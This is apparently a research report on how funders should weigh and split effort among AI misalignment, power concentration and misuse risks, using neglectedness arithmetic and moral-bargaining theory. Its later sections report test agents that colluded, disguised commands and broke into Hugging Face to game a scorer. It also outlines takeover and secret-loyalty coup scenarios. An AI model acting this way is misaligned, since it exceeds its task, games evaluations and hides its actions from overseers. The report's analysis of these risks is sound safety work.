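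Girven describes a series of exercises in which policymakers, researchers and company leaders respond to an imagined AI crisis. The team ran 52 sessions in a year across nine scenarios, ranging from economic disruption to rogue AI agents. The aim was preparedness rather than prediction. Two-hour games with a few scenarios resemble the older scenario planning that RDM expanded with computers, and they show how people behave under pressure, which is hard to learn from a model.

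The main obstacle to a full analysis is the lack of a model that links AI policies to risks. Climate researchers could use existing models, but an AI study would have to build one from disputed judgements. It could start with the factors that Forethought's researchers identified in the merger debate, such as China's reaction, the quality of oversight and the security of model weights. The study would assign each factor a plausible range, and its first useful result would be a description of the conditions under which each arrangement fails.

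## Finding where the next unit of effort does most

A government choosing between a single project, licensed projects and open access has to compare the total expected loss under each option. A donor or researcher usually needs to know only where one more dollar or person would reduce expected loss the most. The largest risk may not be the best place for it, because far more people may already be working on that risk.

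People often confuse the question of where to add effort with the question of which policy to choose. If few people work on preventing power grabs, that is a reason for more people to work on it, but not a reason for a government to prefer open access. The government's choice depends on the difference in loss between the options, which the table of probabilities and weights already covers.

### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

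With licensed projects and *s* at 0.5, the worked example's invented figures give a loss of 10 points from AI takeover, 3.5 from power grabs and 0.6 from misuse. Takeover makes up 71% of the total. Someone who looked only at the size of each loss would spend every new dollar on preventing misalignment.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* scores each problem by multiplying its scale (how much harm it does), neglectedness (how few resources it receives) and solvability (how much of it a given increase in resources would remove). A smaller problem can therefore rank above a larger one if it is neglected enough.

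In a simple model, a risk causes a loss of *L* points and receives *R* dollars a year, and each doubling of spending removes the same share, *f*, of the remaining loss. The next doubling costs *R* dollars and removes *f* × *L* points, or an average of *f* × *L* ÷ *R* points per dollar. The first dollar of that doubling removes more than the last, at a rate of *a* × *L* ÷ *R* points per dollar, where *a* = −log₂(1 − *f*). *L* measures the risk's scale, *a* measures its solvability, and a small *R* means it is neglected.

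If doubling the spending on either risk removes 10% of it, *a* is about 0.15 for both and cancels out of the comparison. The value of the next dollar spent on each risk is then proportional to the loss from that risk divided by current spending on it.

MacAskill guesses that misalignment gets 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour as the concentration of power. He counts only people in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where effort does the most good. If the ratio is 10, the next unit of effort does 3.5 ÷ 10 × 10 = 3.5 times as much good against power grabs as against misalignment. If the ratio is 100, it does 35 times as much.

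The next unit of effort does equally well on either problem when misalignment has about 2.9 times the resources that power grabs do (10 ÷ 3.5), so MacAskill's estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the answer at this value of *s*. The comparison is much closer when *s* is lower. At *s* = 0.1, the loss from power grabs is only 0.7 points, and the next unit does between 0.7 and 7 times as much on power grabs as on misalignment. Neglectedness therefore makes the dispute about *s* less important but doesn't settle it.

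The advantage of funding work on power grabs also shrinks as that work receives more money. Suppose misalignment work receives $1 billion a year and work on power grabs receives $10 million, and each doubling removes 10% of either risk. At first, the next dollar does 35 times as much good if it is spent on power grabs. If spending on misalignment stays the same, a dollar does equal good in either area once spending on power grabs reaches about $220 million. After that, further money should go to both. How to divide a budget when people disagree about *s* is a separate problem.

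### Current spending and staffing

Spending on misalignment is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest grantmaker in the field. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). In the simple model, a dollar added in 2026 does about a sixth as much as one added in 2024, unless the risk has grown or the opportunities have improved.

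Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the other large funders. Its expected totals for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, although many are best guesses and they count some money twice because funders give to each other. The list covers more than misalignment. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million, also funds defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

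Figures for power concentration are harder to find. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on the subject, worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. In 2026 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, opened another with its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*. The request offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year in twelve areas, such as detecting secret loyalties and overseeing governments' use of AI, but gave no total budget.

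The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) may have added much more. It planned to give $2–4 million through a track on using AI to empower the disempowered, and warned that AI could also concentrate wealth and power further. According to Manifund, the fund recommended $31.2 million through its Freedom Track and $8 million through its Fairness Track, compared with $13.5 million through its main track. But those choosing grants in each track could consider any eligible application, so the combined $39 million from the Freedom and Fairness tracks is probably an upper limit on what this round gave to work on power concentration.

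There is a similar gap in staffing. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that only tens focus directly on power concentration. The table uses 30 for "tens", and its last column uses the worked example's invented losses.

| Comparison | Misalignment | Power concentration | Ratio | Effect of the next unit on power grabs, compared with misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
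| People, from 80,000 Hours | 1,000 | 30 | 33 | 12 times |
| Grants in 2025, from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours | $351 million | $4 million | 88 | 31 times |
| Grants in 2026, from Coefficient Giving and Manifund | $1 billion | $39 million | 25 | 9 times |

All three ratios fall within MacAskill's range, but they are rough. The 2025 row leaves out private grants for power concentration. The misalignment figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, and including that spending would raise the ratios.

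For misuse, the answer depends almost entirely on which spending you count. 80,000 Hours puts yearly spending on preventing and reducing disease outbreaks at about $130 billion. It thinks less than $10 billion of that helps with worst-case pandemics, and probably less than $100 million goes to the most effective work against them. If the example's 0.6 points of misuse loss came entirely from pandemics, and misalignment received $1 billion, the next dollar on misuse would do 0.6% as much as the next dollar on misalignment if you count $10 billion of pandemic spending, and 60% as much if you count $100 million.

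An added dollar and an added person can also have very different values. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that donors hope to give tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but have too few advisers to find and check projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the role's importance. Still, Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams, and $1 billion divided among them is about $23 million each. If grantmakers are scarce, a skilled one may be worth more than a donation of many times their salary.

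### When neglect is a poor guide

The simple model assumes that doubling the effort against either risk removes the same share of it, but power grabs might be much harder to prevent. If doubling the effort removed 10% of the takeover risk but only 1% of the power-grab risk, the next unit of effort would prevent about 0.33 to 3.3 times as much power-grab risk as takeover risk, instead of 3.5 to 35 times as much.

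Nobody knows what share of effort should go to preventing power concentration, because so few people have tried it. 80,000 Hours is hopeful partly because nearly everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most of today's powerful people. It also thinks alignment audits and better security inside AI companies look achievable. But a leader already in office could remove an inconvenient safeguard, and AI progress might give one developer such a large lead that nobody else could check it.

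Another assumption is that the first dollars have the most effect. This is often true, because people can start with the easiest and most promising projects, but a new field may first need to train people and work out what the problem is. Suppose work on preventing power grabs receives $10 million, and everything up to $40 million pays only for groundwork that has no effect alone. After that, each doubling removes 10% of the risk. A donor who adds $20 million then achieves nothing unless others follow. A donor who adds $70 million removes 0.35 points, compared with about 0.95 if no groundwork had been needed. The same $70 million would remove about 0.10 points if spent on misalignment, so preventing power grabs is still the better choice, but only for a donor who can fund work beyond the groundwork or expects others to contribute.

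Power grabs may also be less neglected than they look, because some work on misalignment, such as alignment audits, already protects against them. If misalignment receives $1 billion, and $50 million of that pays for audits and security that help equally against power grabs, then total spending against power grabs is $60 million rather than $10 million. The advantage of spending the next dollar on power grabs falls from 35 times to about 6 times.

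Courts, journalists and legislators also work against the concentration of power, but these comparisons leave out their budgets. Their work should count to the extent that it would still be effective against someone with advanced AI. 80,000 Hours worries that AI could undermine existing checks and balances, which would justify leaving most of this work out. Someone who expects those checks to remain largely effective should count more of it, and will think power grabs less likely and less neglected.

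### Projects that raise another risk

Neglectedness indicates how much a project might reduce one risk for a given amount of effort, but it leaves out the project's effect on other risks. Cutting the chance of a power grab by one percentage point is worth as much as cutting the chance of AI takeover by *s* percentage points. A project that does the first but also raises the chance of AI takeover by *s* percentage points therefore has no net benefit, however few people work on power grabs. If *s* = 0.5, a rise of half a percentage point in the chance of takeover is enough to cancel the benefit.

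The reverse limit is looser when *s* is below 1. An alignment project that cuts takeover risk by one percentage point would have to raise power-grab risk by 1 ÷ *s* points to cancel its benefit, or 2 points when *s* = 0.5 and 10 points when *s* = 0.1.

80,000 Hours suggests giving more people access to the best AI whenever this is safe, so that nobody gets far ahead, but wider access could also raise misuse risk. At *s* = 0.5 and a misuse weight of 0.2, a one-point cut in power-grab risk would be cancelled out by a 2.5-point rise in misuse risk. 80,000 Hours thinks misuse risk need not rise if the safeguards are good enough, so the value of this proposal depends on safeguards that a different group of people is working on.

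A project can even shift the risk of a power grab from one group to another. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, but it may make it easier for officials to do so. If the first risk falls by 1 percentage point and the second rises by 0.8, the project has removed only 0.2 points of risk. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, says that some people in the field mainly fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state. These two groups may disagree about whether the same measure helps at all.

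80,000 Hours calls the problem one of the most pressing in the world, yet it advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly. One reason is that there are few jobs and no measures it would confidently recommend to large numbers of people. It also fears that careless work could backfire:

- People who stand to gain from concentrated power might organise against safeguards once they noticed them.
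- Detailed accounts of how a small group could seize power might give such a group ideas.
- Public alarm might start the pre-emptive scramble for power mentioned earlier.

These dangers are greater in a small field, where a single clumsy campaign can shape how politicians see the whole subject. 80,000 Hours recommends seeking feedback from people with good judgement, using less hostile language and preferring work that would be hard to misuse. For example, a published method for auditing AI systems is harder to misuse than a detailed plan for a coup. Longview Philanthropy excluded partisan projects and asked applicants to consider whether their work could be misused or could worsen the risk from AI that seeks power. Even audits carry some danger. Longview warned that tools for checking how companies train AI could let a government control that training.

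### Where people in the field would send someone

In February 2026 MacAskill surveyed people at the Existential Security Summit. He asked them to rank nine areas by where they would place a very capable person who could work productively on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI that seeks power came second. The effect of AI on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risk was fifth.

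The question was about an added person, so the result does not show that respondents think a power grab is more likely or worse than an AI takeover. The result is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which takeover causes most of the damage but the next person does more good working on power grabs. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of those at the meeting. People at such events also hear the same arguments and may adopt each other's priorities.

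80,000 Hours ranks loss of control of AI first, power concentration second and engineered pandemics third, but calls them "nearly tied". It says people should also consider their skills and the openings they have, because an excellent opportunity on a lower-ranked problem can be worth more than a mediocre one on the top-ranked problem. For instance, it says biosecurity badly needs people who can run organisations and engineer cheaper protective equipment. Someone with those skills might do more there than in a new field that is still working out which projects would help.

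## Dividing effort among competing worldviews

How much good the next dollar does depends on *s*, the weight of a power grab, and a fund's managers may disagree about *s* for reasons no study will settle soon. They could spend the whole budget according to the view they find most convincing, or divide it among several. Philanthropists have argued about this choice for a decade, mostly over causes such as global health and animal welfare.

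### The case for backing several worldviews

Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. People with different worldviews can disagree about facts, about values and about how to reason when evidence is poor, and these disagreements are hard to separate. For example, he roughly estimates that campaigns to free hens from cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best health charities if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, but no good if hens don't matter at all.

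The dispute about *s* also involves both the factual question of whether a dictatorship that relied on AI would last for centuries and the question, mostly one of values, of whether a civilisation of AI systems with decent values would be a good future.

The simplest policy is to act only on the best guess about which worldview is right. Investors spread their money because a large loss could ruin them, but failed grants don't ruin a donor in the same way. Karnofsky accepts this, so he gives other reasons for spreading the money.

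One is diminishing returns. He guesses that giving ten times as much to a cause such as AI risk would do only about twice as much good. If one of ten worldviews favours projects five times as good as the others' projects, spending everything on it achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while ten equal shares achieve 5 + 9 = 14. If returns fell in the same way at every scale, the best division would give that worldview about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, for a total of 15.7 units. The argument fails if one worldview's projects are thousands of times better than the rest.

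In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year over the next decade would probably pay for the best work on a cause like AI risk. His former organisation now expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. If the field hasn't grown enough to use that much money well, the case for spending some of it on other worldviews is stronger than it was.

He also appeals to fairness. Before knowing which of them will be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever becomes rich will support everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. By Karnofsky's figures, the rich person would then achieve half as much for their own cause, but the others would achieve far more than they could alone. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that worked with Open Philanthropy, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets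 and agree to split the winnings. But nobody made this agreement, and a donor who is sure the others are wrong may not feel bound by it.

The last main reason is that a fund with staff and knowledge in several areas can quickly move money between them if its beliefs change. Karnofsky would not recommend the approach to someone who gives $100,000 a year or less, or to anyone who is confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

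Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one. *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, justifies this mainly with the philosophical argument that some worldviews can't be compared on a common scale. It accepts that the policy fails to maximise impact by any single standard, and that many philosophers would dispute the premise. The four worldviews favour global health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Misalignment, misuse and power grabs all fall under global catastrophes, so the categories don't determine how to divide money among the three. A fund would need a finer division, for example by *s*.

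### Separate buckets of money

In 2018 Open Philanthropy described a plan to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. One would serve the long-term future, one would help people in the near term, and one would help both people and animals in the near term. Each bucket's size would start from the probability that someone would endorse its worldview after long reflection. A worldview would get more money if it had more at stake, if other philanthropists neglected it, or if it offered unusually good opportunities. The organisation expected to put more than half its money into the long-term bucket.

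A hypothetical fund for reducing AI risks has $20 million a year and two teams, each controlling half the money. The takeover team thinks *s* is 0.1, and the power team thinks it is 1. These figures, and all the project effects below, are invented.

If the teams disagree only about facts, the fund should average their estimates. Separate budgets are more useful for disagreements that would remain if everyone accepted the same facts. Averaging seldom leads to a split. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the example of Jane, who has 60% confidence in a moral theory that rates deworming five times as highly as soup kitchens, and 40% in one that rates soup kitchens five times as highly as deworming. Suppose both theories share a scale, on which each gives its lower-rated charity a 1, and returns don't diminish. Deworming then averages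 3.4 and soup kitchens 2.6, so averaging would have Jane give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it more natural for her to split the money 60/40.

### Why fixed budgets can waste money

Sempere, in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that fixed budgets make a funder contradict itself. When it funds a project in one cause and turns down a project in another, it reveals something about how it values the two causes. If good projects come up in different causes from year to year while the budgets stay the same, the values it reveals in different years conflict.

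In the invented fund, suppose moving $1 million from the power team to the takeover team this year would cut the risk of AI takeover by 0.03 percentage points but raise the risk of a power grab by 0.02 points. If the fund keeps the budgets equal, it acts as if *s* were at least 1.5. Next year, the best new projects concern power grabs, and moving $1 million the other way would cut power-grab risk by 0.04 points but raise takeover risk by 0.01 points. Keeping the budgets equal now implies that *s* is at most 0.25. Making both moves would have lowered each risk by 0.02 points, which is better whatever *s* is. Economists call a change like this, where somebody gains and nobody loses, a Pareto improvement.

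Sempere would rather have funders estimate the relative value of projects in different areas and spend where the next dollar does the most good. He thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. He discloses that his employer, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, works on such estimates, and he concedes that they are very rudimentary for speculative long-term causes. Estimates also cannot settle disagreements about values, which Coefficient Giving thinks are the deepest ones.

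Trading can fix the problem without agreement on *s*. The power team could lend the takeover team $1 million this year and get it back next year. But nobody knows in advance whose projects will be best next year, so the teams may prefer a conditional deal. Open Philanthropy suggested one in 2018, in which the long-term bucket would get more money if the risk of civilisational collapse turned out to be above some level, and the near-term buckets would get more if it fell below another. The two AI teams could agree that the takeover team gets more if tests catch AI models hiding their goals, and the power team gets more if a government moves to merge AI projects.

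Sempere doubts that trading is enough, because the result depends on who negotiates better or is more stubborn. He acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's real system was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticises. His argument also leaves out some benefits of stable budgets. Open Philanthropy found that they help specialist staff plan, and that they save the fund from comparing every grant with those in all its other causes.

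### Grants that cancel out

Splitting a budget works well when the benefits add together. If the takeover team pays for alignment research and the power team pays for better oversight of governments' use of AI, each grant can lower a risk without undoing the other. But sometimes both teams fund efforts to influence a single shared decision, and if they push it in opposite directions, they may achieve nothing.

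Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which Jane is torn equally between a theory that wants more happy people to exist and one that thinks creating people is wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or malaria nets. With *f*, *c* and *m* as the shares of her money that go to each, the theories score her choice like this:

- More people is better: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
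- Creating people is wrong: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

If she gives half to fertility and half to contraception, the two programmes cancel out and both scores are 0. If she gives everything to malaria nets, both scores are 3. Neither theory ranks the nets first, but both rank them above the split.

The invented fund has the same problem if a government is deciding between a single project and open access. The takeover team rates a single project 4 points better, and the power team rates open access 3.2 points better, each by its own standard. In this example, a $10 million campaign raises the probability of a team's preferred outcome by 10 percentage points, and $10 million of alignment audits cuts takeover risk and power-grab risk by 0.1 points each. The table shows each team's estimate of the fund's gain, in points.

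| Takeover team pays for | Power team pays for | Gain at *s* = 0.1 | Gain at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Campaign | 0 | 0 |
| Campaign | Audits | 0.51 | −0.12 |
| Audits | Campaign | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| Audits | Audits | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Each team does better by its own standard if it campaigns, whatever the other team does. But if both campaign, they spend $20 million and change nothing, when both would prefer two sets of audits. Independent budgets therefore lead to the wrong result, even though each team spends its money sensibly. The fund's director can solve this by enforcing an agreement that neither will campaign.

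Unequal budgets waste money as well. If the takeover team spent $16 million campaigning for a single project and the power team spent $4 million campaigning against it, the effect would be about the same as spending $12 million on the first campaign alone. The fund could do that and spend the other $8 million on audits, which both teams would prefer.

### Bargaining and moral parliaments

When several such deals would benefit everyone, the sides need a rule for choosing one. Under a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, they calculate how much each side would gain from each deal compared with having no deal, multiply those gains, and choose the deal with the largest product. A deal that gives each side a gain of 4 (product 16) beats one that gives them gains of 2 and 6 (product 12).

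The Nash bargaining rule doesn't need a shared scale, because multiplying all of one side's scores by ten leaves the best deal unchanged. Someone who thinks a power grab could lead to torture on a vast scale therefore can't dominate the bargain with very large scores, as they could dominate an average. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a theory more influence by raising its gain to the power of the decision-maker's confidence in it. Splitting a theory into two identical copies, and dividing the confidence between them, then changes nothing. If a fund instead gave every worldview on its list an equal share, anyone could get more money for a worldview by listing three versions of it.

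A moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, also relies on negotiation. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), a person imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group might win, so the majority has a reason to offer it a compromise. In fact, the person takes the option with the most votes. This works only because the imaginary delegates don't learn that there is no lottery, which real teams in a fund would soon notice.

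If the two teams had equal weight and could not agree on what to recommend to the government, the fallback might be a coin flip between their favourites. The losses, in points, are:

| Outcome | Takeover team (*s* = 0.1) | Power team (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Single project | 9.6 | 20.4 |
| Open access | 13.6 | 17.2 |
| Coin flip between those two | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| Licensed projects | 11.3 | 17.6 |

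Both teams prefer licensed projects to the coin flip, although neither ranks them first. The power team gets 75% of what it would have gained by winning the coin flip, but the takeover team gets only 15%. The takeover team could fairly ask for something more, such as a larger share of next year's budget.

The fallback affects the deal. If it is the coin flip and the teams can also agree to lotteries, Nash's rule selects an 87% chance of licensed projects and a 13% chance of a single project. If the fallback is each team's worst outcome, the rule selects licensed projects with certainty. This supports Sempere's complaint that negotiated results depend on arbitrary features of the negotiation. A fund can limit the problem by setting the fallback before anyone knows which decisions will come up.

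Philosophers have not settled whether bargaining is better than averaging. In a draft paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively rank bargaining below at least one form of averaging. In their published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they find it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### When there is no compromise

The deal over licensed projects holds only if takeover risk under licensing is below 10.3%. If that risk were 11% instead of 10%, the takeover team would lose 12.3 points and would prefer the coin flip.

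Whether both teams accept licensing also depends on their weights. If disagreement leads to a lottery with odds proportional to those weights, the takeover team accepts licensing only if its own weight is below 57.5%, because above that it prefers its chance of getting a single project. The power team prefers licensing to the lottery only if the takeover team's weight is above 12.5%.

The two sides may also have nothing to trade because there are only two options and each side wants a different one. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss someone deciding whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, with 10% confidence in a theory that recommends pushing and 90% in one that recommends against it. One answer is a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing, which one of the three authors finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". The other is to do what the more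 credible theory recommends, which here means not pushing.

Deals often become possible when people consider several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person who is split between two theories and faces two unrelated choices. One theory gives much more weight to the first choice and the other to the second, so the best bargain is to follow each theory on the choice to which it gives more weight. Someone who took the choices one at a time would miss this bargain.

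The pair of policy measures from the discussion of imprecise probabilities works the same way. The takeover team would gain 1.7 points from the measure against takeover and lose 0.6 from the measure against power grabs. The power team would lose 1 point from the first and gain 3 from the second. Each team would block the measure that hurts it, but if both measures were adopted, the takeover team would gain 1.1 points overall and the power team 2.

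Newberry and Ord note that considering decisions separately can also produce a cycle. With three equal groups of delegates, one majority may prefer a single project to licensing, another may prefer licensing to open access, and a third may prefer open access to a single project. This cannot happen in the worked example if the groups differ only about *s*, because licensing is never anyone's last choice. It could happen if one group thought licensing combined the worst features of the other two options. Considering every decision at once would remove the problem, but nobody could work through so large a bargain. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense to choose which decisions to consider together.

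### A procedure for a funder

A fund with several worldviews among its staff or donors could proceed in this order:

1. List the worldviews that somebody in the fund would still defend after hearing the objections, with the value of *s* that goes with each. Average out disagreements that are only about facts.
2. Give each worldview a weight. Open Philanthropy considered asking every interested staff member to fill in their own figures, then discussing the differences and reporting the medians to the funders, who would make the final decision.
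3. Rate each project by the standard of every worldview, and start with projects that nobody opposes.
4. Bargain over the remaining projects, with a fallback agreed in advance. Look for trades across projects and across years.

The table shows the third step applied to five invented projects that cost $10 million each. The campaign for licensing makes licensed projects 10 percentage points more likely and each of the other two options 5 points less likely. The public register of governments' AI use cuts power-grab risk by 0.15 points, but it raises takeover risk by 0.02 points because it takes officials away from safety testing.

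| Project | Gain at *s* = 0.1 | Gain at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Campaign for licensed projects | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Public register of governments' AI use | −0.005 | 0.13 |
| Campaign for a single project | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| Campaign for open access | −0.40 | 0.32 |

A compromise that everyone accepts isn't necessarily the best use of money. Nobody opposes the audits or the licensing campaign, but both teams get more from the audits, so the audits should be funded first, until extra money for them would no longer be useful.

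The register requires a small deal because the takeover team would lose 0.005 points from it. That team would gain 0.011 points from another $1 million of audits. If the power team pays for both the register and the audits, each team comes out ahead.

Unlike a government, a fund can decline to support either of the two opposing campaigns. This has the same effect as funding both equally and leaves the $20 million for other work.

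## Revising the weights as AI systems become more capable

Any weighing of the three risks depends on assumptions about what AI systems can do, and those assumptions go out of date. As systems improve, each catastrophe becomes more or less likely, at different times and by different amounts. How severe each would be changes much less, because an AI takeover would be roughly as bad in 2035 as in 2027. A risk therefore gains weight mainly when its catastrophe becomes more likely.

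Forecasters disagree about when AI will reach any given level, so it is easier to plan by what the systems can do than by the year:

| What AI systems can do | Risk that gains weight | Why | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a novice | Misuse | More people could attempt an attack | Novices with AI succeed at laboratory work much more often than novices without it |
| Act alone for days | Misalignment, and misuse in hacking | A system can take thousands of steps before anyone looks | Agents break out of tests, cooperate without permission or hide what they did |
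| Carry out most AI research | Power concentration and misalignment | A few people can direct the work, and leads grow quickly | Research keeps its pace without most of the staff |
| Outperform people at nearly everything | AI takeover and power grabs | Rulers and AI systems no longer need people's cooperation | Armies and ministries run on AI that nobody outside can check |

The stages can overlap or arrive out of order. A system might do excellent AI research and still give poor advice about laboratory work.

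### Helping a novice

The best evidence on the first stage comes from a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

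Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

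AI helped much more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The gap between the two results might mean that the hard part of biology is manual skill, which a chatbot cannot teach.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, based on the trial's transcripts and notebooks. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 finished. A rereading of the records showed that 27 of the 56 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt or never chosen the right ones, and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%, not 21%, which makes manual skill look like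 less of an obstacle. The AI had often given bad advice, and the 2026 models that the team tested no longer made several of the same mistakes.

Nobody can tell whether the 31 people would have failed anyway, and better advice from a model does not guarantee a finished experiment. Still, the trial is weak evidence about current models, so someone who lowered their estimate of misuse risk because of the trial should raise it part of the way back.

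*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how to decide in advance what a new result would mean. The forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The worked example uses invented numbers. If every misuse catastrophe in it also became twice as likely, licensed projects would beat open access until *s*, the weight of a power grab, reached 1.07, up from 0.87. Someone with *s* at 1 would then switch from open access to licensing.

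A trial of novices may also measure the wrong people. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that AI's help to experts matters more for the worst catastrophes and will come sooner. There are far fewer experts than novices, but an expert needs much less help to become dangerous. If the argument is right, misuse risk could rise while every trial of novices finds no benefit from AI.

### Acting alone for days

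In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Many had exercises that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave each other messages in a system that stored software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They already had a way to produce the answers, but believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they attacked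 mainly to learn how it worked. Agents joined although they recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some risked failing their own exercise to help the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one of its commands.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model that only OpenAI staff could use, running with reduced safeguards.

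Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, speaking for herself, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That operation could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control its research. Governments that depended on those models might then lose control too.

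She used 50% to rate how alarming the behaviour was, not to estimate the probability of a takeover. One reader doubted that most of the ways to seize physical power would exist within six months, and another blamed OpenAI's weak precautions. The agents also had a narrow goal, a passing score, and made little effort to fool human investigators.

The incident bears on an argument Barak made the same month in an essay on Windows on Theory. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may pursue a task in the wrong way but do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, developers can use one AI to watch another, because two systems with different instructions will not conspire. The agents' goal fits his description, but their cooperation fits it less well, since agents with different exercises worked together and some accepted losses for the group. However, they were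 all trying to defeat the same scorer, and a monitor with no stake in the score might still have reported them.

How much the break-in should raise someone's estimate of takeover risk depends on how surprising it would have been if no takeover were coming. Suppose the chance of takeover was 10%, as it is for licensed projects in the worked example, and such a break-in is three times as likely if a takeover is coming as it is otherwise. The odds then rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25%. If careless security would probably have led to a break-in either way, the break-in might be only 1.5 times as likely, and the chance of takeover rises to about 14%.

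If every option's takeover risk rose in proportion to that smaller change, the single project would be best until *s* reached 0.61 instead of 0.44. But the rise may not be proportional, because no outsider could use the model at fault, and a single project would also keep its strongest models inside. If the incident removed the single project's advantage on takeover risk, licensed projects would beat it whenever *s* was above 0.04.

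### Carrying out AI research, and the three routes to a coup

AI seems able to do parts of research. Barak cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, with a 125-page summary of its reasoning. METR's investigators needed AI agents to get through their evidence, but couldn't fully trust the agents. Neither example shows that AI can run a research programme. Counts of finished tasks or lines of code can rise while people still choose every question and catch the mistakes. Better evidence would be a company moving most of its researchers to other work and still improving its models at the same speed.

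This stage matters for power concentration because human researchers are a check on the people they work for. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup, and each needs different abilities:

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | Where it must be in use |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Replace officials, engineers or soldiers, including with robots | Inside the government, the army or an AI company |
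| Secret loyalty | Pursue a hidden aim flexibly and pass every test for it | Inside the army or other powerful institutions |
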